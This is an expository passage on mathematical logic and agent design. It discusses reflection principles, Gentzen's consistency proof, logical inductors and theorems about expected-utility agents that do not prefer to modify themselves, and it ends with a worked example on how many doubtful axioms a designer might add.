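Others claim only a weaker kind of support. *Truth is Simple* (Horsten and Leigh, 2017) starts with reflection and simpler axioms of the form "'φ' is true if and only if φ", and derives the axioms about compound sentences from them. Horsten and Leigh hold that a person with a justified belief in a theory T is *entitled* to reflection for T. Entitlement, in Crispin Wright's sense, requires that we have no sufficient reason to think reflection fails, and that any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions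 no more secure. *On Reflection* (Horsten, 2021) likewise argues that reflecting on a theory can give us warranted belief in new principles without justifying them.

Cezary Cieśliński starts from an attitude weaker than belief. He takes accepting T to mean believing that each of its theorems is "believable", meaning there is normally good enough reason to believe it. Under one of his axioms, if it is believable that every instance of φ is believable, then it is believable that φ holds of every number. His system makes ω rounds of uniform reflection believable. Łełyk and Nicolai object that this result depends on counting proofs in the enlarged system as good reasons. If only proofs in T count, no new arithmetic becomes believable. A sentence and its negation can also both be believable, so the designer would still have to choose between them.

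Entitlement and believability may make it reasonable to add an axiom, but they don't indicate how likely it is to be true. A designer has to know this probability when a false axiom would be harmful.

### Evidence from outside the theory

In the 1930s Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by assigning an ordinal below ε₀ to each PA proof. If a proof ended in a contradiction, a simple procedure would turn it into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. So if there is no such sequence, PA is consistent.

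Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent is elementary except for one assumption, that induction works along an ordering of length ε₀. PA can't prove this assumption, but the assumption isn't just a restatement of PA's consistency. PA uses induction on arbitrarily complicated properties, whereas Gentzen needed induction only on properties that a computer can check, although along a much longer ordering. The proof gives a designer more reason to trust PA if they distrust complicated properties more than long orderings, but not if they find the assumption about ε₀ less obvious than PA itself.

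Walsh argues that such proofs are valuable mainly as explanations: Gentzen's proof explains why arithmetic is consistent, whether or not it convinces us that it is. Walsh also describes a theorem of Georg Kreisel, Joseph Shoenfield and Hao Wang which shows that a proof can have this form without giving us a reason to believe the theory is consistent. For any reasonable theory, there is a description of an ordering such that induction along it proves the theory consistent. The consistency statement is hidden in the description, as it was in Turing's codes, so nobody could recognise the induction as valid without already knowing that the theory is consistent.

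Autonomous progressions guard against hidden information of this kind because an accepted theory must certify each code before anyone uses it. This gives the designer a reason to trust the code, but trusting the reflection step requires a separate reason.

Another kind of evidence is that natural theories appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength. Set theorists have extended ZFC in several directions, guided by different and sometimes incompatible ideas of what sets are like. According to Walsh, these extensions can still be ranked by strength, and they agree about arithmetic: a stronger one proves the arithmetical theorems of a weaker one and more. Above a certain strength, the same is true of theorems about the real numbers. If these theories were badly wrong about arithmetic, we might expect different approaches to produce different errors.

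It is hard to say how strong this agreement is as evidence. Walsh mentions that the pattern could be an illusion caused by too few examples. Set theorists also discard a theory when they find a contradiction in it, so the remaining theories are not a random sample. And the ordering is only relative, so it implies that if one theory is inconsistent, all the stronger ones are too, but it doesn't show where inconsistency might begin.

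One could also try to build consistency into the definition of a proof. Whittle describes a version of PA in which a proof counts only if no proof of the same length or shorter has the opposite conclusion. If PA is consistent, this version has exactly the same theorems as PA, and it can prove its own consistency in this special sense. But Frege's inconsistent system could do so too if we modified it the same way, so the designer would still want to know whether the original system was consistent.

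Turing expected some judgement of this kind to remain. In his dissertation he divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of judgements made without conscious reasoning, which are often but not always correct. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging an argument so that the intuitive judgement required at each step is as hard to doubt as possible. Gentzen's proof is a good example of ingenuity, since it reduces trust in PA to a single judgement about an ordering.

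### Trust as a probability

If intuition can be wrong, the designer can express trust as a probability. A simple version of the implicit commitment argument still holds. If T is sound, reflection for T is true, so reflection is at least as probable as the soundness of T. A designer who is 95% sure that T is sound should be at least 95% sure of reflection for T.

The harder problem is where the first probability comes from. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study how mathematicians make best guesses about unproved statements, usually by treating quantities as independent until they notice a connection. This works well for many questions about prime numbers. But they mention a crude version that treats a statement about all numbers as an enormous conjunction, which gives almost every such statement a probability of 0. Con(T) is a statement about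 all numbers, so the crude version would give it a probability at or near 0 for every theory T.

A better-behaved method is the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 on mathematical sentences and treats them as probabilities. Over time it receives more theorems of a base theory such as PA. By definition, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

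Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors learn to trust stronger theories in the following sense. For any consistent theory S with recognisable axioms, such as ZFC if it is consistent, and any computable function f, the inductor's probability on day n that S has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Each of these statements is true, and PA can prove it by a finite search. The inductor's probabilities serve as market prices, so if they kept falling well short of 1, a trader could profit without limit by buying the statements and waiting for the proofs. Since f can grow very fast, the inductor becomes confident long before anyone could complete the search.

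If S contains PA, PA does not prove the full consistency statement, Con(S). A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its base theory doesn't prove, so the probability that an inductor over PA assigns to Con(S) converges to a number below 1. If PA is sound, the limit is also above 0. It may be 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the inductor. The general guarantee is only a small positive lower bound that shrinks with the complexity of the sentence.

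Logical inductors also come to trust their own later beliefs. If an inductor conditions today on its probability for a sentence φ being above p on some later day, it gives φ a probability of at least p, up to an error that vanishes over time. This holds for sentences from any efficiently generated list. The result resembles a reflection principle, with high probability in place of proof. The condition "above p" has to phase in gradually around p. With a sharp cutoff, the sentence "my probability for this sentence on that day will not be above p" would be a counterexample, since it is false whenever the condition holds.

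These results are weaker than an axiom. They describe what happens in the limit and don't give a day by which the beliefs become accurate. An axiom also lets an agent prove general statements about everything its successor might do, which a probability of 0.99 does not. But an agent that maximises expected utility often doesn't need a proof. If its probability for Con(PA) is 0.9, it will turn on the lamp with the safety device whenever a 90% chance of lasting light is worth the effort of pressing the button.

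### Agents that see no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues prove three theorems giving conditions under which an expected-utility agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself. The agent's policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the policy to assign certain actions to other observations. Demski and colleagues call the results mathematical sketches.

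The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, Wei Dai's version of updateless decision theory that chooses the whole policy at once. It assumes only fairness, which means that two policies that lead to the same behaviour have the same expected utility, even if one gets there by self-modification. So any self-modifying policy is no better than an ordinary policy that behaves the same way from the start. But the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

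UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so its decisions can fail to coordinate. Suppose we ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming its decisions are good.

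The third theorem has the agent reason about how it decides, without knowing which actions it will choose. It makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Forcing a response by self-modification has the same expected utility as giving that response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will choose each action by maximising expected utility.
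- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation stays best when it also takes into account its best ordinary response to another.
- The agent expects an action chosen by maximisation to be at least as good as the best action it can currently identify.

The last assumption serves much of the purpose that reflection served for the proof-based parent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the principle that a parent should not have to predict its successor. The theorem therefore removes the Löbian obstacle for these agents, but it relies on a strong assumption about the agent's own estimates instead of a trusted axiom.

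Logical induction might eventually supply a weaker assumption, since a logical inductor's self-trust is a theorem. But Demski and colleagues note that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the inductor would solve the problem.

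### An illustration: how many levels to add

Suppose a designer is choosing how many increasingly doubtful axioms to give an agent. At level n the agent has the first n axioms. Let q_n be the probability that all of them are true, and g_n the gain from problems that the agent can solve at level n but not below. If all the axioms are true, the agent gains the total G_n = g_1 + … + g_n. If any of them is false, it gains nothing and loses L. The expected value of level n is then

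V(n) = q_n G_n − (1 − q_n) L.

Moving up from level n to level n+1 pays when

q_(n+1) g_(n+1) > (q_n − q_(n+1)) (G_n + L).

The left side is the expected gain from the new problems, and the right side is the added risk of a false axiom multiplied by what the agent would lose, including the gains it already had.

The figures in the next table are invented. Each new axiom has a 99% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The first is worth 100, and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. A false axiom loses the agent 1,000.

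| Level | Chance that all axioms are true | Gain from this level | Total gain if true | Expected value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 99.0% | 100 | 100 | 89.0 | +89.0 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 50 | 150 | 127.1 | +38.1 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 25 | 175 | 140.1 | +13.0 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 12.5 | 187.5 | 140.7 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 6.25 | 193.75 | 135.2 | −5.5 |

The designer should stop at level 4, but this answer depends on the assumed loss from a false axiom and the assumed chance that each axiom is true. If a false axiom caused a loss of 10,000, the designer should not adopt even the first level, because the expected loss of 100 would exceed the expected gain of 99. If each axiom had a 99.9% chance of being true and the loss stayed at 1,000, the designer should go up to level 7.

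The sequence PA+1, PA+2, PA+3, ... does not fit this table. If PA is sound, all these theories are sound, so after the first level the probability never falls and the risk of falsehood gives no reason to stop. The table better models a designer who adds the consistency of second-order arithmetic (a theory of numbers and sets of numbers), then of ZFC, and then of ZFC with larger and larger cardinals. Each of these axioms brings a new doubt. The model also leaves out drawbacks that true axioms can have, such as making the agent harder for others to predict.

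The designer can make this calculation because the designer can believe an axiom to a degree, based on evidence such as the track record of similar axioms. A purely proof-based agent can't use such evidence. If its theory T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T), and the agent gives no weight to a sentence it can't prove, however likely the sentence is. The agent also can't account for the risk that one of its present axioms is false, because T proves all of them.

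If the designer added the table's figures to the agent's axioms, the agent could prove that level 4 has the highest expected value, but the 99% would still be the designer's estimate. An agent built on a logical inductor could compute its own probability for Con(T), though the value it settles on depends partly on how the designer built the inductor.
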